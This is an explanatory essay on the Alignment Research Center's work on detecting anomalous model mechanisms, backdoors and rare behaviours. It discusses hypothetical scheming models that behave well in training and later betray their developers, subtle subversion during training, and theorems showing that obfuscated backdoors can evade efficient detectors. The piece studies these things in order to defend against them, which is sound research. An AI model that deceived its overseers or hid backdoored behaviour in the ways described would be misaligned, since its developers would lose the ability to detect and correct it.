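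He asked what exactly would be happening in the vault, and which circuit would naturally handle both the normal case and the theft. He set aside cases where the model predicts the video wrongly, but a model might also be right by luck. Suppose it has a crude rule that diamonds on camera stay on camera, and a robber swaps in a perfect fake. The model then predicts the video correctly by its usual mechanism, without representing the swap.

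No method that reads the model's internals could catch that theft. Christiano's claim doesn't cover it either. He says only that if every small explanation of the behaviour on D also applies to x*, then the model doesn't "know" that anything odd is happening. How much this gap matters depends on how often a model can accurately predict the results of tampering without representing the tampering itself. That should be harder when the tampering is elaborate than when it is a simple swap.

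Kumar then complained that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies. He argued that if "knowing" just means that a different explanation applies, no counterexample is possible and the problem has been solved by definition.

Christiano disagreed, and listed ways to test whether the approach was wrong. Researchers could look for a model that intuitively "knows" the difference between two mechanisms even though no explanation separates them. They could also run a test that doesn't depend on what a model "knows", by looking for a trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors even though no explanation distinguishes this from normal behaviour. Once they had a working method, they could test it on backdoors and sensor tampering.

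Christiano acknowledged that all of these tests are hard to carry out without a definition of explanation. He compared the situation to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge before anyone knows the result of the first. That is a fair answer to the charge of unfalsifiability, but it also makes his failure to find a counterexample weak evidence that none exists.

### Does a scheming model act for its usual reason?

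Christiano also hopes to detect deceptive alignment. He imagines a model whose goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible, and which predicts videos accurately because it has concluded that its survival depends on it. On D, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it eventually lies to help a robot rebellion, its answers vary for strategic reasons, though the same parts of the model may be active as before.

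Matolcsi doubts that this difference is enough. He argues that a scheming model always does whatever is most useful at the moment for gaining power in the long term, so it behaves well in training and betrays its developers for the same reason. If the usual reason is defined this broadly, the betrayal isn't an anomaly, whereas a very narrow definition will cause false alarms when behaviour is harmless but unfamiliar. He never understood why ARC believed there must be a definition in between.

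Christiano had answered a similar objection from another commenter, Vikrant Varma, in 2022. Suppose the model repeatedly considers whether to tell the truth or turn against its developers, and on D always decides to tell the truth. Replacing the outcome of this decision with the constant "tell the truth" doesn't change the model's behaviour on D, so an explanation that uses the constant fits D perfectly. But that explanation doesn't account for the model's behaviour on a new input where it decides to lie, so the detector flags that input.

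Mark Xu gave Filan a more vivid version, in which a model keeps checking whether it would get away with murder and the answer is no throughout training. Checking is part of the model's normal behaviour, so detection should depend on whether the answer is yes, which would be abnormal.

The reply gives a reason to expect a suitable definition in between, at least when the decision is a separate step in the computation. The explanation can keep the model's general aim and replace only the decision that never varied. But a network might not contain a separate decision to hold constant. Its preference for power could be spread across the same circuits that choose every word, so replacing part of them might also change its normal behaviour.

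Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have made small, invisible acts of subversion during training. Suppose the model slightly slants 1% of its answers on D and attempts something disastrous on one input in ten million. With ε = 0.001, an explanation that assumes constant honesty leaves too much of the normal behaviour unexplained, provided that f registers the slanted answers. Every plausibly good set must then include the decision to deceive, which may also explain the disastrous attempt. Catching the attempt would require treating small and large deceptions as different mechanisms.

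This difficulty remains without a distribution shift, since the rare opportunity for disaster comes from D like every other input.

### Comparing with a slow model that people trust

Because "anomaly" is hard to define, ARC often studied a simpler problem that Matolcsi calls safe distillation. Developers have a trusted but very slow model T. They train a faster and smarter model U to do the same tasks, but worry that U will occasionally give a harmful answer on purpose. In this problem, an anomaly is any input on which U behaves differently from how T would. The detector has to find these inputs without running T, in about the time it takes to run U.

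With fresh samples, developers can use T directly to bound how often the two models disagree. If they run both on a million random inputs and find no disagreement, the rule of three puts the disagreement rate at no more than three in a million, at 95% confidence. They can also use T to measure a detector's errors on a sample. They still need a detector because they can't run T on every new input.

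Matolcsi accepts that safe distillation is easier to define than the general problem. The detector could in principle work, since U has learned to solve the same problems and some part of it may contain what T would answer. But he doesn't see how having T would help find that part. As he vaguely understood it, ARC planned to match circuits in U with the parts of T that play the same role, then use those circuits to predict T's answer.

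Matolcsi thinks chess shows why this could be hopeless. T could be minimax, which chooses a move by working through every possible continuation of the game, and U could be a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move. But minimax takes exponential time and examines positions that U never does, so he can't imagine matching its steps with U's activations, even to detect when U plays badly on purpose. It could be just as hard to match a language model that answers at once with one that reasons at length.

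The problem gets worse if the models use search engines or consult people, because they then agree partly because of a fact about the world, such as what a search is likely to return, and no analysis of their weights will reveal it. Matolcsi's earlier post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), raised the general problem. An explanation must rest on some unexplained facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if it also rests on the assumption that the model behaves well when asked, it could miss a deception.

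According to a comment added to that post in 2026, evidently by Christiano, ARC once expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities that needed no explanation. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, including how much losing its queen reduces a model's chance of winning against a given opponent. It would take for granted only facts about the data or the environment, such as a calculator giving correct results, and would prefer the simplest facts that are sufficient. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated a fact as the model itself, so an explanation shouldn't start from it.

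This clarifies what an explanation may assume and answers part of the worry about search engines, but it doesn't show how to match U with T. According to the comment, the changes also make the overall agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. For chess, researchers would have to explain the strong network's play from its weights, which is far beyond what ARC has managed with networks of a few hundred parameters.

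### Where the idea stands

Christiano wrote in 2022 that researchers need to define explanations, find them, test whether they apply to a given input, and limit the number of partial explanations so that the detector doesn't flag everything. Any of these steps could fail. Experiments with simpler detectors offer little reassurance. Johnston and colleagues found none that worked across all models and tasks, although their detectors didn't use explanations of this kind.

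Four years later, ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View* that the idea still lacked serious evidence and a well-defined conjecture. He couldn't begin to say how the method would work, and didn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic that it was possible. He thought that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in ways its developers didn't intend. But he listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan, and said that ARC had mostly set it aside while trying to understand why models perform well at all.

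Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and the priorities he describes in *Returning to ARC* are similar. He still believes that mechanistic explanations will help developers train models on the causes of good results instead of the results themselves. ARC had done little recent work on this because he thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He puts the chance that finding them is feasible for neural networks at less than even.

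In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher counts false alarms in anomaly detection among the most serious objections to the agenda, but reports that Christiano still thought they could be overcome. Neither side can show that it is right without a precise statement of the method. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan from outside ARC, tries to supply one. It describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an open problem that might be tractable, and aims to propose mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

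## When is such detection provably possible?

ARC has proved theorems about detecting backdoors, but not about the harder problem of detecting unusual mechanisms. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a function and a defender tries to recognise the input that triggers it, and shows when the defender can win.

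### The backdoor game

Every function in the game answers 0 or 1 and belongs to a class F that both players know, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
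4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender has a complete description of the function and can draw further samples from D. If the attacker can't find an f* that obeys the rules, the defender wins that game. Guessing wins half the games. The class counts as defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins nearly always, even against an attacker who knows it.

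The trigger and the ordinary input both come from D, so there is no distribution shift. Someone who saw only the input could do no better than guess which of the two it was, however many samples they had for comparison. Any evidence must therefore come from how the function processes the input.

The random trigger also makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger along with both functions, the defender would have no way to tell the original function from the altered one. For the same reason, the attacker has to commit to f before seeing x*. Otherwise they could start with a function that already behaved oddly at x* and produce f* by removing that behaviour.

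Goldwasser and others had shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect by examining the model alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore also give the defender an input.

### How much room the attacker has

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the attacker may change the answer to only one of them, so ε is 0.001. If F contains every possible table of 1,000 answers, the attacker can fill in f by flipping a coin for each entry, then reverse the entry for x*. The altered table is still 1,000 random coin flips, independent of x*, so no defender can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power.

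Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and each function in F outputs 0 below some cutoff and 1 from the cutoff upwards. To change the output on x*, the attacker must move the cutoff past it, which also changes every output in between. The attacker may change only one output, so x* must be right next to the cutoff, and the chance of that is at most 0.2%. A defender who never raises the alarm therefore wins at least 99.9% of games.

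The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this difference in flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers. The tables have a VC dimension of 1,000, while the cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1 because no cutoff outputs 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win nearly always if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The highest win probability this defender can guarantee is at least 1 − 15dε and, unless guessing does better, at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

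The winning strategy adapts a method that other researchers developed against poisoned training data. For d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 inputs from D and record the given function's answers.
2. From these answers alone, predict the answer to the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat many times with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

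If the function has a backdoor, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f* differs from f. A sample without such an input is the same as one taken from f, so the defender can use it to predict what f would have answered. A known learning method makes these predictions with an error rate of at most d/20,001, or 0.05%. Because the samples are independent, contaminated ones rarely form a majority, so they rarely change the result of the vote. A single sample of ten million would work badly because it could contain about 100 changed answers, and the defender could learn the backdoor from them. The defender wins at least 99.85% of games.

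In this game, rarer backdoors are easier to detect, because a smaller ε restricts the attacker more. But the defender sees a trigger in half the games, and triggers are much rarer in a stream of inputs from D. The proof allows this strategy to raise false alarms on up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs, while f* differs from f on at most 0.001%, so there could be 100 false alarms for each correct one.

The defender can also get a more normal version of a suspicious function without retraining, by picking at random from nearby functions, with a probability that falls exponentially as disagreement with the original grows. This gives almost the same guarantee. Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising for real models, because it requires only one draw and developers might approximate it by making small random changes to the model's weights.

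### Defence with limited computing

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow for large problems. An efficient algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can use random examples to find a rule that is very probably almost right. Christiano and colleagues show that any such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the vote.

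The defender can also win on classes of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, at least when programs can consult a shared source of random answers. In a class of functions whose answers are all random, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal backdoor and the defender wins by always accepting. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn these functions. The example still works if each function may have one exception written openly in its description. The attacker can then insert a backdoor, but the defender can detect it by reading the exception.

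Both examples are artificial. Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer.

Suppose each input is a list of 40 fair coin flips, trees have at most 100 leaves, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 100 million. The original tree outputs the first flip. To change the answer on a random trigger, the attacker can add a branch that applies only when 27 flips match the trigger, which happens on one input in 134 million. The trigger then reaches a leaf after 27 checks instead of one.

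The defender can raise the alarm whenever the path to the leaf checks 14 or more coins. A random input reaches any given leaf of this kind with probability at most 1/16,384, so even if all 100 leaves were that deep, the false alarm rate would be at most about 0.61%.

Misses are equally rare. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on every coin either path checks. To keep such inputs below one in 100 million, the two paths must check at least 27 coins between them. If the altered tree's path checks 13 or fewer, the original tree's path must check at least 14, and a random trigger leads to a path that long at most 0.61% of the time.

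This defence runs the tree only once, so it needs much less computation than any method that has to learn the tree. It flags answers from leaves that few inputs reach, which resembles Christiano's proposal for finding unusual mechanisms if each leaf is treated as a reason for the answer. False alarms stay rare because a tree with 100 leaves has too few rarely reached leaves for them to receive many inputs in total.

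The proof requires all inputs to be equally likely, and the idea doesn't extend easily to other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read, who compared two formulas made of AND and OR gates. One outputs 1 only when the last two bits are both 1. The other also outputs 1 when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. With 40 bits, the formulas disagree on one input in about 1.1 trillion. Read wrote the second formula so that every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that examines one gate at a time would find nothing unusual about the input on which they disagree.

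Rewriting Read's formula in a simpler form exposes the backdoor, because one part of the new formula is almost always 0 but becomes 1 on the trigger. But the defender has to find a suitable rewriting. Whether formulas in general are efficiently defendable is an open question.

### What obfuscation can hide

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for general programs under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result is for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates.

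The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. *Indistinguishability* obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might calculate an answer step by step, while the other has the answer stored. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the guarantee more loosely, as hiding everything about a program except its inputs and outputs. Cryptographers have constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied but unproven assumptions.

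The attacker also needs a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. It must be possible to "puncture" the key, which means altering it so that it works on every input except one and gives no usable information about the answer there. The proof compares three programs, all obfuscated:

- The original program computes every answer with the full key.
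- An intermediate program uses a key punctured at x* and has the correct answer for x* stored.
- The backdoored program is the same as the intermediate one, except that the stored answer is reversed.

The original and intermediate programs always give the same outputs, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. The intermediate and backdoored programs differ in one stored bit. Without the full key, the correct bit looks random, so an efficient defender can't tell whether the attacker has flipped it. The defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing at telling the original program from the backdoored one.

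The defender has all the information it needs, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation the search would take. The programs differ on a single input, so ε is tiny compared with 1/d, and a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every game. The defender can also run the program on any input and inspect every intermediate value.

Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. So if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method of reading a finished model's weights and activations can detect every backdoor, even when all inputs come from the training distribution. As Christiano holds, an explanation of the backdoored program still exists, but such a method can't find it.

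### Watching the model being trained

A defender with the full secret key could easily win by computing the original answer to the input and comparing it with the program's answer. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Jacob Hilton (2024) concluded that people who want to detect deception from a model's internals should look at its training data and watch the model during training. They might then see the backdoor being inserted.

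*A Mike's-Eye View* describes this as part of ARC's plan. Developers would record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, and use the record to predict how the model behaves. If the model learned that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer, the record would include that fact even if no human knew it. The developers' estimate of the model's behaviour would then take into account a harmful plan that relied on the fact. Cryptographic arguments suggest that extracting all such facts from a finished model is infeasible, but ARC thinks it is probably feasible during training.

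This is still a hope. The secret key in the proof is a short string that settles the question immediately, whereas a training run consists of a huge number of small changes to the weights, and nobody knows which of them matter. ARC says that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a serious warning sign. It has suggested that future research could study the idea by changing the game so that the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation.

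### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

The backdoor theorems concern altered functions. Christiano asks a wider question in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* If a function can produce the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, is there always an efficient way to tell which one produced it on a given input?

His hardest example is the old test for primes that checks whether n divides xⁿ − x, which Carmichael numbers also pass. A number n passes for every x exactly when it has no repeated prime factors and, for each prime factor p, n − 1 is a multiple of p − 1. A prime passes trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. The Carmichael number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the same test for very different reasons.

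Carmichael numbers hardly matter when numbers are chosen at random. There are 1,229 primes and seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000, so a random number in that range that passes the test for every x is prime 99.4% of the time. Christiano is more worried about an AI that searches for a number that passes the test and has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number, just as the vault's owner may end up with a plan that tampers with the cameras.

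A stronger test can tell the two cases apart. If n is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1. So 561 can't be prime, because 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but its square root 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The Rabin–Miller test looks for such square roots using a few random numbers in place of 2, and it detects any composite number with high probability.

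So primes and Carmichael numbers aren't a counterexample, and Christiano knew of no other pair of clearly distinct mechanisms without an efficient way to distinguish them. But he worries that the stronger test doesn't follow automatically from the weaker one. People used the weaker test for many years before anyone found a better one in the 1970s. Similarly, a network might learn something like the weaker test when nobody has a way to learn the stronger one. He would be more optimistic if researchers found a general method for turning the weaker test into the stronger one, perhaps by identifying which parts of the weaker test to randomise.

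Christiano guessed that there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected sensor tampering. He noted that a claim about all circuits would have consequences throughout mathematics, and that it is hard to look for counterexamples without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". Nobody has yet supplied that definition, so the conjecture has been neither proved nor refuted.

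The obfuscation theorem doesn't refute it either. For each backdoored program, a very simple check can tell the mechanisms apart, namely whether the input equals x*. The theorem shows only that a defender can't efficiently find this check from the program, but that makes the check useless for detection in practice.

If some mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently, training a model to report tampering honestly would fail along with anomaly detection, because gradient descent can't find an efficient test that doesn't exist. Christiano's alternatives include making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task properly, or at least can't happen by accident. An AI would then have to tamper deliberately, which might require it to represent the difference between tampering and doing the task properly.

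### What the theorems imply for trained networks

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. It is very unlikely to produce a punctured key inside an obfuscated program, so the impossibility theorem doesn't show that trained networks hide backdoors this way. But ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that most trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers can't read them. Although the theorem rules out a detector that works on every network, one that works on the networks people train may still exist.

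The positive results don't transfer easily to neural networks either. A network's VC dimension is roughly its number of weights, so for a network with 100 billion weights, the guarantee of winning 99% of games requires ε below about one in 150 trillion. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, and that the vote should outperform its bound whenever learning does. ARC also argues that ε should be small for a deceptive model, because training would correct any misbehaviour common enough to appear in the data.

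The assumption of a random trigger is a bigger problem, because a scheming model misbehaves on inputs selected by its own reasoning. These may look nothing like a random sample from D, even when every input comes from D. The vote also requires training new models, which ARC expects could reproduce the deception, since a similar training process caused it. Checks on how a model computes its answer, like the depth check for trees, might avoid this problem, but researchers have few examples of them.

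*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for the case where attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels installs a general rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure can learn that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same procedure. For the same reason, an attacker can't use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

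Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models, trained on 10,000 triggers, recognised it on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models still scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule.

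The defender in these tests has thousands of labelled triggers, and half of the lists are triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko generated labels by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers and recording its responses. This worked when a trigger consisted of a few secret strings, but most runs failed when it required ten. The vault's owner is worse off, with no labelled examples of tampering and no fixed response that reveals it. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover a model that becomes deceptive without labels marking when to deceive.

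## How can one estimate a behaviour too rare to appear in the samples?

The backdoor theorems are about judging a single input. A developer may also need to know how often a behaviour occurs on D, even if nobody has seen it happen. This is low probability estimation, the task of finding the probability that a checker C returns 1 on M(x) when x comes from D.

Counting occurrences works only if the behaviour appears in the samples. As Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an average of zero doesn't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A million samples will contain no occurrences 99.99% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second, and both probabilities are below the 3/n bound. Yet over a trillion uses, the first probability means about 100 occurrences, while the second means a one in 100 million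 chance of even one.

### Searching for inputs that cause the behaviour

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, on which the behaviour is more common, and then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) under D and q(x) under the new distribution, it counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1 when it produces the behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when 30 fair coin flips all come up heads, which happens about once in a billion inputs. A researcher can instead generate inputs with coins that come up heads 90% of the time. About 4.2% of the inputs then trigger the behaviour, so 10,000 runs contain about 424 hits. To correct for the biased coins, the researcher weights each hit by 0.5³⁰/0.9³⁰, or about one in 45.5 million, and divides the total by 10,000. The estimate is close to the true value of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a standard error of about 5%.

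This can go wrong if the behaviour has a second cause. If 30 tails also triggered it, the true rate would double, but the biased coins would almost never produce 30 tails, so the estimate would stay the same.

With a language model, the researcher doesn't know in advance which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton studied the probability that a model outputs one particular token. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest one. Gradients show roughly how much each change to the input would raise the target token's logit. Wu and Hilton used them in two ways:

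- The independent-token method makes helpful tokens more likely at each position, but still draws each position separately.
- The random-walk method changes one token at a time and tends to move towards inputs with a high target logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together.

### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that chosen output.

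They therefore also tried to estimate probabilities from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, without having to find an input that produces the behaviour. Their main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's last activations into two parts, a and b, which it assumes are independent. It then combines the a from one input with the b from another.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target token only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is that high on one input in 30,000. If they are independent, both are high together on about one input in 900 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about two with a high a and two with a high b, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every a in the sample with every b gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and about five of these have both values high. Sorting the values lets one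 count these without checking every combination.

Recombining helps most when both parts contribute equally, and adds nothing if a alone determines the output. The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but it chooses them only to be uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For instance, if x follows a bell curve centred on zero, x and x² are uncorrelated although x completely determines x². When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of importance sampling, which they attribute to the independence assumption.

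A simpler baseline is to fit a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, and use the curve to estimate how often the gap would close.

### What the first experiments found

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Python code tokens, English words and Spanish words. They drew each token independently, so most inputs were gibberish. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then tested the methods on up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, allowing each method about 65,000 model runs.

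They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score punishes underestimates more.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
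| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the advantage on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But the estimates were rough. A method would score 1.48 if every estimate were 3.8 times too low, or if every estimate were 11 times too high. The best constant guess scores the same as estimates that are all 5.3 times too low or all 36 times too high.

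The scores also make the methods look better than they would be in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the score infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which raised the zeros to a small positive number. A developer estimating a real rare behaviour would not have true probabilities to fit such a formula to.

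Importance sampling performed best, but Wu and Hilton remained more interested in methods that don't search for bad inputs. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training a model to lower an estimate that doesn't depend on finding failures could reduce risks that adversarial training misses.

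### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu approached the same benchmark by dividing one rare event into a series of common ones. Their method, called GA-AMLS, works on activations near the model's output:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D and fit a probability distribution to the activations.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations, and score each by how far the target token's logit is above or below the highest other logit.
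3. Set a threshold that 40% of the activations reach. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move all the activations in small random steps, following the fitted distribution but rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold each time, until the threshold reaches zero and the target token wins.
6. Multiply together the fractions that survived each stage.

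With 40% surviving each time, 23 stages are enough to get below one in a billion, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Parulekar and Liu also wanted a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their score is based on the integral

∫ (t − p)(t + δ)^(−α) dt, taken from t = p to t = q.

The small number δ keeps the result finite. The other setting, α, determines whether the score penalizes underestimates or overestimates more. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more. Setting α = 2 and δ = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's score. Parulekar and Liu then weight the results so that an estimate that is wrong by a given ratio counts about the same whatever the true probability is.

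| Method | Roughly equal penalties (α = 1.5): 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Underestimates cost more (α = 2): 1 / 2 / 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

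Lower scores are better, so importance sampling went from best to worst, largely because it often returned zero for the rarest tokens and Parulekar and Liu didn't adjust the zeros before scoring. They also fixed a bug in the recombination method, which improved its results.

The choice between the other two methods depends on which errors matter. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does better when underestimates are more harmful. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination.

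Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for very rare tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain tokens, GA-AMLS no longer beat recombination on every model under equal penalties. Its advantage was mostly on the rarer tokens.

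The fitted distribution is another source of error. In a check on 12 hexadecimal targets, GA-AMLS with a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of them. The distribution used in the main experiments, which makes extreme activations more likely, reduced this to 8%. However, a developer can't run this check on a behaviour that is too rare to measure, and some of the extreme activations may not correspond to any possible text.

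### Deducing the probability from structure

ARC hopes to avoid much of this guesswork by working out a model's average behaviour from its weights. *Competing with sampling*, by ARC, gives a simple example. Suppose the checker returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and someone who understands the model can see that the conditions are independent on D. If each holds on one input in a million, all three hold with probability

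10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A researcher would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see this happen once, but only about three million to see each condition once. A hundred million samples per condition would contain about 100 occurrences of each, enough to estimate the product of their probabilities to within about 17%. Over a trillion uses, the chance of any failure would be about one in a million, whereas a billion samples without a failure would, alone, allow up to 3,000 failures.

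This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. This matters for deception because a model that decides to cause harm could bring about all the necessary conditions at once. ARC's report on tail risk argues that such a decision also makes deceptive models detectable. Catastrophic actions are too complicated to happen by accident, so a deceptive model takes them far more often than a harmless one does. An imprecise estimator can therefore tell the two apart, provided it detects the conditions under which the model would act deliberately.

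The explanation that provides this structure could be as long as the model and just as hard for people to read. ARC wants an algorithm to calculate the probability from it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how good such an algorithm can be. If a researcher runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more samples. The principle says that every type of network has an estimator, and every network of that type has an explanation no longer than roughly the number of its weights, such that for every ε:

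1. The estimator takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
3. It is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy this version just by containing the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts, because a short explanation can't contain the answers for all of them.

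ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, a mechanistic estimator calculates the average from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because it would change its estimate for only the 100 inputs it checked, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

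If the 100 inputs are random, the mechanistic answer is plainly worse, because the rule of three shows, at 95% confidence, that the network returns 1 on at least 97% of inputs. ARC responds that a network which always returns 1 must have some structure that makes it do so, and that an estimator given a short explanation of this structure can also return 1. Sampling doesn't identify reasons for behaviour, but an estimator that has to find them for common behaviour might find them for rare behaviour too.

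A mechanistic estimator may still run the network on some inputs. In another of ARC's examples, a circuit takes 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and it returns 1 on about 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations. There may be no deeper reason for the 49%. The explanation is only that the other 90 bits don't matter, which lets the estimator get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 cases. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would have a standard error of half a percentage point.

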